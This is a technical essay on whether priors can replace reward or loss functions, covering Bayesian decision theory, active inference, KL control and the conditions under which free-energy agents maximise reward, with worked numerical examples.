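*Statistical Decision Theory* treats the prior and the loss function as separate parts of a Bayesian decision problem, and without the loss function the decision is not determined. With a prior probability of 0.3 for rain, a loss of 4 for getting wet and a loss of 1 for carrying an umbrella in the dry, the best rule is to follow the forecast. If the two losses are swapped, an umbrella is worth carrying only when the probability of rain exceeds 4/5. A forecast of rain raises that probability only to 0.63, so a person with the same prior should never carry one.

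It is true, though, that priors and loss functions can partly stand in for each other. Written out in full, the Bayes risk of a rule is

$$r(\pi, \delta) = \sum_\theta \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\;\pi(\theta)\,L(\theta, \delta(x))$$

The prior π(θ) and the loss L(θ, a) appear in this formula only as a product. So if we multiply all the losses in a state by some positive number, divide that state's prior probability by the same number, and rescale the prior to sum to one, every choice stays the same.

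Suppose one person gives rain a prior probability of 20% and assigns a loss of 4 to going without an umbrella in the rain and a loss of 1 to carrying one in the dry. Multiplying each loss by the prior probability of that weather gives a weight of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for a mistake in the rain and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for a mistake in the dry. A second person gives rain a probability of 50% and assigns a loss of 1 to either mistake, so both weights are 0.5. Because each person weights the two mistakes equally, both will carry an umbrella exactly when the forecast they have seen is more probable in rain than in the dry, however reliable the forecast is. An observer therefore could not tell them apart by watching when they carry umbrellas.

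Offering them bets may not help. If a pound mattered as much to each of them on a wet day as on a dry one, the second person would pay up to 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and the first person only 20p. But if money mattered four times as much to the first person when it rained, she would also pay up to 50p.

The statistician Herman Rubin made a general argument of this kind in 1987. According to Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, Rubin was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian statistics and used the weakest axioms he could, but they led him back to maximising a weighted sum of utilities. The weights, however, need not be probabilities. In a single known state, a person's choices determine her utilities only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, since utilities of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same choices as 5, 8 and 11. Each state can have its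 own multiplier α, so the weight on a state is

$$w_i = \pi_i\,\alpha_i$$

and her choices reveal the product without revealing its factors. Rubin compared this to combining the utilities of several people, where there is no common scale either. He concluded that coherent behaviour doesn't require a separation between utility and prior, though one can add axioms that impose it.

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that standard axioms yield a unique prior only if we assume that a given consequence has the same utility in every state. Choices can't confirm this assumption, and without it infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

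Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the ambiguity to test how people choose what to do. They switched people between "metamers", pairs of prior and cost function that call for the same behaviour. Someone who has only learned by trial and error what to do can carry on as before, but someone who works it out from a prior and a cost function has to revise both, which may show in her behaviour during the change. The results supported the second explanation in a task about timing intervals, but not in one where people adapted their movements to rotated visual feedback. So in some tasks people seem to represent priors and costs separately, even though their settled behaviour would fit many combinations.

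### Where the exchange breaks down

The exchange between prior and loss works only for a factor that depends on the state alone. Changing the prior from π to π′ multiplies every loss in state θ by the same number, π′(θ)/π(θ). If that number is positive, it can't change which of two actions is better in that state. Nor can it change how the gap between one pair of actions compares with the gap between another pair:

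$$\frac{\pi'(\theta)\,\big[L(\theta,a)-L(\theta,b)\big]}{\pi'(\theta)\,\big[L(\theta,c)-L(\theta,b)\big]} = \frac{L(\theta,a)-L(\theta,b)}{L(\theta,c)-L(\theta,b)}$$

With two actions, each state has only one gap, and changing the prior can have the same effect as changing the size of that gap, which is why the umbrella example worked. With three actions, each state has several gaps, and the prior multiplies them all by the same number, so it can't set them independently.

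Suppose the person with losses of 4 and 1 also owns a good raincoat, with a loss of 1 in the rain and 0.3 in the dry. The raincoat is her best choice whenever the probability of rain is between 1/11 and 7/17 (roughly 9% and 41%). If we try to move everything about her losses into the prior, we are left with a neutral loss function that is 0 for the best action in each state and 1 for any other. The umbrella is best in the rain and going without either is best in the dry, so the raincoat's neutral loss is always 1.

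Under this neutral loss function, no prior will make her wear the raincoat. The raincoat's expected loss is 1 whatever the probability of rain, while at least one of the other two options, carrying the umbrella or going without, has an expected loss of at most 1/2. Her real losses in the rain were 4 without protection and 1 in the raincoat. The neutral function makes them equal, and they stay equal under any prior because a prior multiplies both by the same number.

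Even in problems with two actions, replacing a reward function with a prior can make an agent's beliefs less accurate. If the first umbrella owner lives where it rains one day in five, her prior of 20% is accurate. Moving her losses into the prior raises it to 50%. She will still make the right decisions about umbrellas, but after a forecast of rain she will think the probability of rain is 80% when it is really 50%. This matters for active inference, which uses the same model for perception and action, so an agent that stored its losses in its prior over states would have distorted perceptions.

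### States and outcomes

When we moved the higher cost of getting wet into the prior, the probability of rain rose from 20% to 50%. This increase is also odd, because costly states are supposed to have low probability in active inference. Friston and colleagues describe them as surprising, and say that action avoids them for this reason.

The explanation is that the two probabilities are about different things. Wald's states are facts that the decision doesn't affect, such as the weather. A prior over these states can encode how much difference the choice of action makes in each one. Suppose rain also spoiled a picnic, a loss of 10 whether or not the person had an umbrella. Rain would then be much worse for her, but the substitute prior for rain would still be 50%, because the loss would be the same for both actions.

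An outcome depends on both the state and the action. Dry clothes can result from dry weather or from carrying an umbrella in the rain. A preference distribution that assigns probability 0.9 to dry clothes and 0.1 to wet ones favours carrying an umbrella when rain is likely, because the umbrella makes dry clothes more likely.

If the person instead expressed the same wish as a prior over states, she would give dry weather a high probability, say 99%. Rain's prior probability would then be 1%, which is below 1/17, so with losses of 4 and 1 she would never take an umbrella and would get wet whenever it rained. Expressing a desire as a prior in Wald's sense is wishful thinking, and it leads to the outcome she wanted to avoid.

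Wei's equations use separate distributions for the agent's beliefs about hidden states and for the observations it prefers. The theorem can supply only the belief distribution. It provides no way to derive a preference distribution from a reward function, even when all of its conditions hold.

### Building a prior from an optimal policy

To remove the cost function, Friston and colleagues don't rely on the theorem but construct priors directly. The first of their two constructions starts with a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states *x*, a set of actions *a*, a probability T(x′ | x, a) that action *a* leads from state *x* to state *x*′, and a reward r(x) for being in each state. The value of a state is the most reward that an agent can expect to collect from there onwards:

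$$V(x) = \max_a \Big\{ r(x) + \sum_{x'} T(x' \mid x, a)\, V(x') \Big\}$$

Solving this equation gives the best action in every state, a\*(x). The agent's prior then copies the transitions that these actions would produce:

$$P(x' \mid x) = T(x' \mid x, a^*(x))$$

The agent holds this prior with complete certainty, so experience never changes it. At each moment, the agent infers its current state from its observations, predicts the next state from the prior, and chooses the action that makes the predicted observations most likely.

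The prior is copied from an optimal policy, so someone has to find that policy before the reward function can be recast as a prior. The prior is also specific to one environment. If an animal's usual path to the water floods, the transitions T change but the reward for drinking stays the same. An agent that still has the reward function can plan a new route, while an agent with only the transition prior will keep expecting the old one until someone solves the new problem and rewrites the prior.

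Friston and colleagues state that the resulting actions are exactly those of the optimal policy. This is right if the agent knows its current state and every action has only one possible outcome, but the actions can differ when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe path always leads to a puddle with a reward of 1, while a risky path leads to the puddle with probability 0.6 and to a lake with a reward of 10 with probability 0.4. The risky path's expected reward is 4.6, so the optimal policy takes it, and the prior assigns probability 0.6 to the puddle and 0.4 to the lake.

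An agent that maximises the expected log probability of what it will find then scores the safe path at ln 0.6 = −0.51 and the risky one at 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67. It takes the safe path, because the puddle is the more probable outcome under its prior. Choosing the action whose outcomes have the smallest KL divergence from the prior would restore the original behaviour in this example, since the divergence is zero for the risky path and 0.51 for the safe one. Whether the translation preserves behaviour therefore depends on both the prior and how the agent uses it.

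### Building a prior from a goal

The second construction doesn't need an optimal policy in advance. It adds "control states" to the model, which are the agent's representation of what it is doing, and the agent infers them as it infers other hidden states. The goal is a prior over the state at the end of the task. The model's transition probabilities run backwards from that state, specifying how probable each preceding state is, given the current state and the control that led to it.

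The agent then looks for a path from its present state to the goal. This produces beliefs about the intermediate states and the controls that connect them. The agent acts to bring about the next observation on the path and revises its beliefs about the rest as it goes. A further prior over the control states can make some controls improbable, which acts as a penalty on effort.

Friston and colleagues tested this on the mountain-car problem, with the parking place as the goal. They divided position and velocity into 32 intervals each, giving 1,024 states, and allowed five levels of control, ranging from strong leftward to strong rightward acceleration. The agent could observe its state directly and already knew how the car moved, subject to some random variation. Its prior over controls was uniform.

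The simulation lasted 16 time steps. Before each action, the agent revised its beliefs about the whole path eight times. The car first moved away from the goal and then used its momentum to reach it. Its path stayed close to the one the agent had anticipated at the start. The agent was sometimes unsure which control it was using, but its action always matched the control state it considered most probable.

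So a prior about where an agent will end up can produce a plan that includes a detour, with no reward function in the model and no policy specified beforehand. This result is more substantial than the first construction, but it is narrow, because the paper shows a single run from one starting point and has no reward-maximising controller for comparison. Mountain-car is also usually a learning problem, but here the agent started with the knowledge that a learner would have to acquire.

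The method also covers only some reward functions. As Friston and colleagues explain, the method corresponds to problems with a cost on the final state and costs on control. Rewards that build up along the way, such as the grass that an animal eats while walking, don't fit this form as it stands. With a single parking place, there was no need to decide how probabilities should reflect degrees of reward. If there were two, one twice as good as the other, the method would need a separate rule for turning rewards into probabilities, such as the identity between utility and log probability.

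Friston and Ao had avoided solving the reward problem in another way, by building the agent's expectations from the cost function. In their version of mountain-car, the car expects friction to depend on its position. In costly places it expects negative friction, which would speed it up, and at the target it expects strong positive friction, which would hold it there. The real friction is the same everywhere, so the car has to act to make its motion fit these expectations. It explores the valley until it finds the target, then stays there.

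The car needed no training and never calculated a value function. But the researchers still had to supply a cost function that distinguishes the target from everywhere else. The cost function enters the model as a belief about friction, and changing the goal means changing that function.

### Can priors describe behaviour that rewards cannot?

Friston and colleagues also make the opposite claim, that some priors, such as those for the rotating movements in walking and writing, have no equivalent value function. The argument comes from Friston and Ao, who use a theorem by Hermann von Helmholtz to divide any smooth pattern of motion into two parts. One part moves toward higher value, and the other circulates without increasing value. A value function determines only the first part. Friston and Ao accept that one can derive a cost function from any pattern of motion, but they deny that a cost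 function alone is enough to specify every pattern.

This is partly right, because a prior can specify behaviour that no value function over places can single out. Suppose three places, A, B and C, are arranged in a ring, and an agent can move one place clockwise or anticlockwise at each step. A prior can specify that the agent always goes clockwise, from A to B to C and back to A. For a value function over places to make this the only optimal behaviour, B must be worth more than C, so that the agent at A goes clockwise. For the same reason, C must be worth more than A, and A must be worth more than B. These three requirements contradict each other. If all three places have the same value, going clockwise is optimal, but so is going anticlockwise or changing direction at random.

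The contradiction depends on attaching rewards to single places, as Friston and colleagues do when they define the decision problem with a reward r(x). Wei, like many researchers in reinforcement learning, attaches rewards to pairs of state and action. With rewards of this kind, we can give the agent 1 for each clockwise step and 0 for each anticlockwise step.

If future rewards shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, every place has a value of 10. A clockwise step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and an anticlockwise step is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so going clockwise is the only optimal policy. The reward function specifies this behaviour, but the value function over places doesn't show which way to move because it is flat. Including the direction of the last move in the state would also work, because one could then reward the state of having just moved clockwise.

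The same method works for any policy that picks one action in each state. If that action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the policy is the only optimal one. This refutes the claim that rewards cannot produce rotating movements. However, a reward function made this way explains no more than the prior in the first construction, because both just restate a policy that was already given.

Priors do have an advantage when behaviour is random. Suppose a foraging animal turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 whenever it reaches a fork. This mixture can maximise expected reward only if both turns are equally good, since otherwise the animal should always take the better one. But if they are equally good, always turning left is also optimal, as is tossing a fair coin. An ordinary reward function can therefore make the 70–30 mixture optimal, but not uniquely optimal,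 while a prior can specify it exactly. The animal would still have to choose each turn with the probability its prior assigns, because if it took the most probable turn at every fork, it would always go left.

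## When does using the reward as a log prior leave the choices unchanged?

The usual way to turn rewards into a goal prior is to make each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. An agent that maximises the expected log of these probabilities makes the same choices as one that maximises expected reward. But active inference agents often use the probabilities in other ways, and then their choices can differ from those of a reward maximiser.

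### The conversion formula

Let r(o) be the reward for outcome *o*, and let β be a positive number, the precision. The preference distribution is then

$$p^*(o) = \frac{e^{\beta r(o)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{o'} e^{\beta r(o')}$$

Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible outcomes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the three possible outcomes have rewards of 0, 1.2 and 2, and β is 1. The exponentials are 1, 3.32 and 7.39, which sum to 11.71, so the probabilities are 0.09, 0.28 and 0.63. A higher β concentrates the distribution on the best outcome. At β = 4, the outcome with a reward of 2 has a probability of 0.96.

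Taking logs gives ln p\*(o) = βr(o) − ln Z. If q(o | a) is the agent's prediction of what will follow from action *a*, then averaging over that prediction gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid a)}\big[\ln p^*(o)\big] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid a)}\big[r(o)\big] - \ln Z$$

Z is the same for every action because the sum runs over all outcomes. Multiplying by a positive number and subtracting a constant don't change which action ranks highest. So the action with the highest expected log probability also has the highest expected reward, for any positive β.

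This completes the proof, which does not use Wald's complete class theorem. It involves no prior over states of the world, no data and no admissible rules. In informal discussions of active inference, people sometimes say that priors and utilities are isomorphic (each can be translated into the other without loss) and cite the theorem as the reason. To the extent that this is true, it follows from the two lines of algebra above.

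*A formal model of interpersonal inference* (Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues, 2014) uses the formula to simulate a trust game, in which players form beliefs about what they and their partners are like. Applying the formula to the returns from each ending, such as money, gives the agent's prior over how the game will end. Moutoussis and colleagues interpret β as the agent's sensitivity to reward, which one could in principle measure in a different task. A separate parameter, γ, represents the agent's confidence that its plans will achieve its goals.

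They made this distinction because many models of choice use a single noise parameter that combines errors, exploration and a real preference for variety. They say that active inference doesn't use ad hoc parameters like an inverse temperature, but their list of symbols defines β as an "inverse temperature over outcomes", so the parameter remains as part of the agent's goals.

### Why a logarithm?

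Other formulas could also turn rewards into probabilities. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, gave three axioms that only the logarithm satisfies. They start from a probability distribution over what a system does. The axioms are that utilities are real numbers, that a more probable event has a higher utility, and that utilities add up. For example, the utility of having coffee and a croissant for breakfast is the utility of the coffee plus the utility of the croissant given the coffee, apart from a constant.

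To see why this leads to a logarithm, set the constant to zero and let f(p) be the utility of an event with probability *p*. If one event has probability *p*, and a second has probability *p* given the first, then both happen with probability p². Their utilities add up to 2f(p), so f(p²) = 2f(p). The same argument for *n* events gives f(pⁿ) = n f(p). The only increasing functions with this property are positive multiples of the logarithm. Putting the constant back gives U = α ln P + constant, where α is positive and corresponds to 1/β in the conversion formula. Ortega and Braun call α the temperature.

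The theorem shows what the conversion must be if utility is a function of probability and adds up in this way. Ortega and Braun postulate that an agent's utilities are a function of probability, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

Their axioms also give utility an unusual meaning. Winning or losing £10 is more probable than winning £10, so by the second axiom it must have a higher utility. In ordinary decision theory, the utility of "win or lose" is between the utility of winning and the utility of losing.

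The difference arises because their utilities for compound events include a bonus for uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H[q] = −Σ q ln q, which is zero for a certain outcome and ln 2, or 0.69, for a fair coin. Ortega and Braun prove that the distribution P that corresponds to a utility function U is the one that maximises "free utility":

$$\mathbb{E}_P[U] + \alpha\, H[P]$$

As α goes to zero, the distribution concentrates on the best outcome, and as α grows it becomes uniform. It models agents with limited resources by penalising departures from their initial behaviour. Maximising expected utility is the special case in which this penalty doesn't matter. So the law describes a system that trades utility against entropy, even though it has the same form as the conversion formula.

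### Three ways to use the same distribution

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 1.2 and an even gamble between 0 and 2. The gamble has an expected reward of 1, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the sure reward. An agent with a preference distribution could choose either option, depending on how it uses that distribution.

One option is to maximise the expected log probability. With β = 1, the sure reward scores ln 0.28 = −1.26. The gamble scores −1.46, the average of ln 0.09 and ln 0.63. The agent therefore takes the sure reward, as the algebra above requires.

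Another is to minimise the KL divergence between the predicted outcomes and the preference distribution. The divergence equals

$$D_{KL}\big[q \,\|\, p^*\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p^*(o)\big] - H[q]$$

The sure reward has no entropy, so its divergence is 1.26. The gamble's divergence is 1.46 − 0.69 = 0.77, so the agent gambles.

The agent could also maximise the log of the expected probability, averaging first and then taking the log. The sure reward still scores −1.26. For the gamble, the average of 0.09 and 0.63 is 0.36, and its log is −1.03, so this agent gambles too.

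To compare the three agents at other values of β, we can find the sure reward that each considers as good as the gamble. An agent takes the sure 1.2 when that reward is below 1.2.

| β | Maximise expected log probability | Minimise KL divergence | Maximise log of expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 3.77 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.69 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.83 |

For an agent that minimises divergence, the gamble is worth its expected reward plus its entropy divided by β, or 1 + 0.69/β. This is below 1.2 only when β is above about 3.5. For an agent that maximises the log of expected probability, the gamble is worth close to 1 when β is small and close to 2 when β is large. This is below 1.2 only when β is below about 0.41, so no single β makes all three agents take the sure reward.

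The KL divergence comes from KL control, an established method that *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) describes. In KL control, preferences are proportional to the exponential of reward, and the agent minimises the divergence between its actual and preferred inputs. This maximises both the expected log preferences and the entropy of the inputs. Friston and colleagues used the same divergence in a 2014 paper on dopamine and decision-making, and Moutoussis and colleagues' simulated players also use it to choose their policies.

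Sweeney and colleagues describe control as inference as adding a variable to the model that marks a course of action as optimal, with a probability that falls exponentially as its cost rises. An agent that chooses the action most likely to be marked optimal is maximising the log of expected probability.

This is easily confused with maximising expected log probability. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) defines a class of "evidence objectives" that maximise the average likelihood of the desired outcomes, and adds that one usually optimises the log instead. In the gamble, the agent takes the sure reward if the log is inside the average and gambles if it is outside.

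### How the choices differ

Maximising the log of expected probability is equivalent to maximising the expected value of exp(βr). So the agent still maximises an expected reward, but this different reward exaggerates the best outcomes, which makes the agent seek risk. For small β, a gamble is worth roughly its expected reward plus β/2 times its variance. The gamble in the example has an expected reward of 1 and a variance of 1, so it is worth about 1 + β/2, which reaches 1.2 at β = 0.4.

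An agent that minimises divergence can behave more strangely. When β is 0.25, it values the gamble in the table at 3.77, so it would still gamble if the sure reward were 3 instead of 1.2, even though neither outcome of the gamble gives a reward above 2.

The agent's choices also depend on how finely the model divides up the outcomes. Suppose the sure 1.2 comes in either a red or a blue envelope, with equal probability, and the model has a separate outcome for each colour. The sure option now has the same entropy as the gamble, 0.69. At β = 1 its divergence is 0.82, against 1.02 for the gamble, so the agent switches to the sure reward, even though the colour doesn't affect the reward.

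No reward function over the outcomes can reproduce all the choices of an agent that minimises divergence. If two outcomes have the same reward, this agent strictly prefers a coin toss between them to having either one for certain, but maximising expected reward never makes a mixture strictly better than every outcome in it.

If each action has one certain outcome, all three criteria rank the actions by reward, at any β. If outcomes are uncertain but every action's outcome distribution has the same entropy, minimising divergence still agrees with maximising expected reward. Otherwise, whether they agree depends on β. With N possible outcomes, entropy can't exceed ln N, so an agent that minimises divergence loses at most (ln N)/β in expected reward. For 1,000 outcomes, that bound is 6.9 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 100.

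*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) similarly contrasts evidence objectives with "divergence objectives", which require an agent to match its desired distribution everywhere. If that distribution is broad, the agent's outcomes should be broad too. The two objectives become identical in the limit where the desired distribution is very sharply peaked.

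### Wanting something and wanting it often

The contrast is clearest for an agent that can bring about any distribution of outcomes. Suppose someone values an apple at 3 and an orange at 1. At β = 1, the formula gives apples a probability of 0.88 and oranges 0.12. If she minimises divergence from this distribution, she will arrange to get an orange 12% of the time, even though she prefers apples. If she maximises expected log probability, she will get an apple every time.

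A person could be willing to pay for an orange when there are no apples and still never choose an orange over an apple. So her willingness to pay doesn't show that she wants some of her fruit to be oranges, as one reply claims. Her reward function describes how much she wants each fruit, but treating the preference distribution as a target makes it describe how often she wants each one, which is a different kind of goal.

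Sweeney and colleagues' account of the log formula has the same ambiguity. They relate log utility to the logarithmic score, which grades a forecaster by the log of the probability she gave to what happened. They show that expected utility equals minus the KL divergence minus the entropy of the outcomes, so it can never exceed minus the entropy. It reaches this ceiling when the predicted outcomes match the preferences, and they say that the agent then achieves its maximal expected score.

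This is true for a forecaster, who can't influence the outcomes and chooses which probabilities to report. An agent has fixed preferences and acts to change the outcomes, so its expected log probability is highest when it gets the best outcome every time. With the rewards of 0, 1.2 and 2 at β = 1, an agent whose outcomes match the preference distribution exactly has an expected log probability of −0.86, while one that always gets 2 has −0.46. The highest expected log probability that any forecast could achieve also rises when the agent makes the outcomes less uncertain.

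Sweeney and colleagues conclude that the frameworks they compare are "not formally identical" but have strong structural similarities, although their title refers to "formal equivalences". In their classification, Bayesian decision theory keeps only the expected log preference, while active inference adds terms for entropy and ambiguity, which can change which action is best.

Minimising KL divergence and maximising expected utility alone predict different choices, so some researchers have tested which better describes how people choose. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* compares the two models. The divergence model explained more of the variance for 21 of 24 participants, but the overall difference was small (R² of 0.81 against 0.78). In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald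 and colleagues (2015) used a simple choice between two options and also concluded that people value the entropy of outcomes (keeping their options open) as well as utility. To the extent that these results support minimising divergence, they are evidence that people don't choose as a reward maximiser with the same utilities would.

### The units of reward

Choices determine utilities only up to an added constant and a positive multiplier, so utility has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the distribution that the conversion formula gives, because it multiplies all the exponentials and Z by the same factor. But the distribution does depend on the unit, because multiplying every reward by 100 has the same effect as multiplying β by 100.

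An agent that minimises divergence takes the gamble if the rewards are in pounds and β is 1. If we convert the same rewards to pence and leave β at 1, the agent takes the sure thing. To get the same choices in both units, β has to be 1 per pound, which is 0.01 per penny.

The necessary β can be very large. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, with rewards of 0.001 and 0. One action leads to the better outcome with probability 0.99, and a second does so with probability 0.5. At β = 1, the preference distribution is almost exactly even, so an agent that minimises divergence from it picks the second action. It prefers the first only when β exceeds about 1,300. If the rewards were 1 and 0, the threshold would be about 1.3.

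An agent that maximises expected log probability takes the 99% chance at any β, so β can't be inferred from its choices. Infinitely many preference distributions therefore fit the same reward-maximising behaviour, and the reward function doesn't determine which one to use. The value of β matters once the objective includes another term, such as entropy or expected information gain.

### Rewards with no matching distribution

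The formula also requires Z to be finite. Z is always finite when there are finitely many outcomes with finite rewards, and Ortega and Braun assume finite probability spaces throughout. With infinitely many outcomes, Z can be infinite even for simple rewards. For example, if an agent is indifferent between all the whole numbers, each has the same reward, so Z is an infinite sum of equal positive terms. The prior would have to give every whole number the same probability, and no probability distribution does that.

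For Z to be finite, the rewards have to fall without limit, and fast enough. Bounded rewards, which people sometimes suggest are enough, make Z infinite: if all the rewards are above some floor, each of the infinitely many terms is at least some fixed positive number. If the reward for the number *n* is −*n*, the sum is finite. If it is −ln *n*, the terms are n^−β, so the sum is finite, and a matching distribution exists, only when the precision β is greater than 1.

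For a continuous quantity, an integral replaces the sum. The formula works well for quantities an organism has to keep near a fixed level. If the reward for a body temperature of *x* degrees is −(x − 37)², the preference distribution is a normal distribution centred on 37, with variance 1/(2β). At β = 2, its standard deviation is half a degree. But the formula fails when more of something is always better. If reward increases with wealth and wealth has no upper limit, the integral is infinite, and no probability distribution over amounts of money can express an agent's desire for as much as possible.

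One can still compare actions when Z is not finite, because the comparison uses only differences between log weights, in which ln Z cancels. The weights are then like the improper priors used in statistics, so it is wrong to say that the agent expects the outcomes it wants with some probability.

Multiplying the exponentials by an ordinary probability distribution can make their total finite, but the log of this extra factor acts as an additional reward. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* describes a version of KL control with such a factor, which represents how the system would behave if left alone. Suppose the agent that is indifferent between whole numbers multiplies its weights by 1/2 for the number 1, 1/4 for the number 2, and so on. It then has a proper preference distribution, but it prefers each number to the next by ln 2.

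Forbidden outcomes cause the opposite problem. A finite reward gives an outcome some positive probability, so a probability of zero requires a reward of minus infinity. Suppose an agent gives death a probability of zero and has to cross one of two roads. Crossing the first is fatal one time in ten, and crossing the second one time in a million. Both have an expected log probability of minus infinity and an infinite divergence, so neither criterion favors the safer road. To rank them, the agent has to give death a small positive probability, which is the same as giving it a very low but finite reward.

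### When does active inference maximise reward?

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) proves results about when agents that minimise expected free energy also maximise reward. It assumes finitely many states, actions and time steps, and an agent that knows the reward of each state and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It obtains the preference distribution by applying the conversion formula to sequences of states.

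When the agent can observe its state directly, expected free energy reduces to the KL divergence between the state sequences it predicts and those it prefers. As in the gamble, minimising this divergence doesn't maximise reward in general. Da Costa and colleagues therefore let β grow without limit. They prove that the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy then has the highest expected reward, and that ties go to the one with the most entropy over future states. Entropy has an upper limit, so differences in expected reward outweigh it when β is large enough. But that limit grows with the length of the plan. With ten states and five steps, there are 100,000 possible state sequences, and at a given β the agent could lose up to 11.5/β in expected reward.

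Their explanation of this result is less accurate than the result itself. They say that in the limit the agent chooses actions so that its prediction "has most mass on reward maximising states". In the gamble, the best outcome has a probability of 0.5 if the agent gambles and 0 if it takes the sure reward, yet for any β above 3.5 it takes the sure reward. Their illustration avoids this problem because its predictions differ only in where they are centred.

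As β grows without bound, the preference distribution approaches a limit that gives zero probability to everything except the best outcomes. An agent that held this limiting distribution couldn't choose between the gamble and the sure reward, because the divergence is infinite for both. The theorem concerns what an agent chooses as β becomes very large, so the preference distribution has to give every outcome a nonzero probability.

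### Planning more than one step ahead

An agent can often collect more reward by responding to what happens than by following a fixed sequence of actions. Da Costa and colleagues use a stricter standard, Bellman optimality, which requires a policy to have the highest expected future reward from every state at every time. Backward induction finds such a policy by working out the best last action in each state, then the best second-to-last action given what will follow, and so on back to the present.

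In the standard active inference scheme, the agent gives each fixed sequence of actions a weight of exp(−G), where G is the sequence's expected free energy. For each first action, the agent adds up the weights of the sequences that begin with that action, and it takes the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit of high β this scheme is Bellman-optimal for a planning horizon of one step, but they say it falls short for longer horizons.

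A two-step example shows why. Suppose the left-hand door leads to a room where each of two levers gives a reward of 0.7. The right-hand door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. In the red room the first lever gives 1 and the second gives 0, and in the blue room the rewards are swapped. An agent that goes right and chooses its lever by the colour of the room can get 1 every time. But any fixed sequence that goes right and then pulls a particular lever gets only 0.5 on average. At high β, an agent using the standard scheme therefore goes left and gets 0.7.

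At lower values of β, adding up the weights can make the agent choose the wrong action even when nothing is random. Suppose each of two doors leads to a room with ten levers. In the first room, one lever gives a reward of 2 and the rest give nothing. In the second, every lever gives a reward of 1. The best plan is to go to the first room and pull the good lever. But each sequence of actions has a weight proportional to exp(β × reward), so the total weights of the two rooms are proportional to e^(2β) + 9 and 10e^β. At β = 1 these are 16.4 and 27.2, so the agent goes to the second room. It chooses the first room only when β exceeds ln 9 (about 2.2).

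A newer, recursive scheme called sophisticated inference avoids both problems. It evaluates each action assuming that the agent will later choose the action with the lowest expected free energy in whatever state it reaches. In the coloured-rooms example, this evaluation includes the fact that the agent will see the colour before pulling a lever, so at high β the agent goes right. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit of high β this scheme coincides with backward induction and is therefore Bellman-optimal for any finite horizon.

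Both results extend to agents that can't observe their state directly, provided that they infer it exactly. Expected free energy then also includes ambiguity, but a high enough β makes the reward outweigh this too. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate inference to save computation, so how much reward it collects in practice depends on how accurate the approximation is. They still expect it to do much better than the standard scheme on most tasks that involve maximising reward.

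The agent must also act on its ranking. In Da Costa and colleagues' standard scheme, it takes the most probable action, but they note that it could instead sample from the probabilities to explore at random. Sweeney and colleagues' agents sample actions this way, and without prior habits, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−γG). Suppose such an agent scores the original gamble by expected log probability alone, with β and γ both set to 1. It correctly ranks the sure reward first but chooses it only 55% of the time. To choose it 99% of the time, βγ would have to be about 23.

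## Why does the equivalence fail when the agent also values information?

An active inference agent chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them, and how much it can learn depends on what it already believes. For example, looking at a coin that has landed is informative only to someone who doesn't already know the result. A reward function over outcomes can't represent this difference, because it gives an outcome the same reward whatever the agent believed beforehand. So even where log preferences and rewards lead to the same choices, adding expected information gain can produce choices that no such reward function explains.

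### Two ways of writing expected free energy

The expected free energy of an action has two equivalent forms:

$$\begin{aligned} G(a) &= -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid a)}\big[\ln p^*(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid a)}\, D_{KL}\big[q(s \mid o, a)\,\|\,q(s \mid a)\big] \\ &= D_{KL}\big[q(o \mid a)\,\|\,p^*(o)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid a)}\, H\big[P(o \mid s)\big] \end{aligned}$$

The first line is the form used earlier, and the second is the divergence from preferences plus ambiguity. To get from one to the other, we can write the information gain as a difference between two entropies:

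$$\text{information gain} = H\big[q(o \mid a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid a)}\, H\big[P(o \mid s)\big]$$

An observation is informative to the extent that the agent can't predict it now but could if it knew the state. The expected information gain is therefore the entropy of the predicted observations minus their expected entropy given the state. The first entropy combines with the log preference to make the KL divergence, and the second is the ambiguity.

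In the waterhole example, walking gives a 0.8 chance of a wet mouth, against a preference of 0.9, so the divergence is 0.04. Ambiguity is zero because the mouth will be wet exactly when the waterhole is full, so the total is still 0.04. Resting in the shade has a divergence of 1.758 and an ambiguity of 0.325, because the mouth may end up wet or dry whether the waterhole is full or empty. The total is again 2.08.

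According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), researchers generally take the first line as the definition because it is easy to interpret, although it is not the expected value of a variational free energy. Some define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) does this in its version of the second line, which is then an upper bound on the first.

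### A coin that is worth looking at

Suppose an agent believes a hidden coin is heads with probability *p*. It can either look at a card that correctly says "heads" or "tails", or take some money. The game then ends, so nothing the agent learns can help it later. Its preference distribution gives 0.2 to each card, 0.3 to the money, and 0.3 to a fourth outcome that neither action produces.

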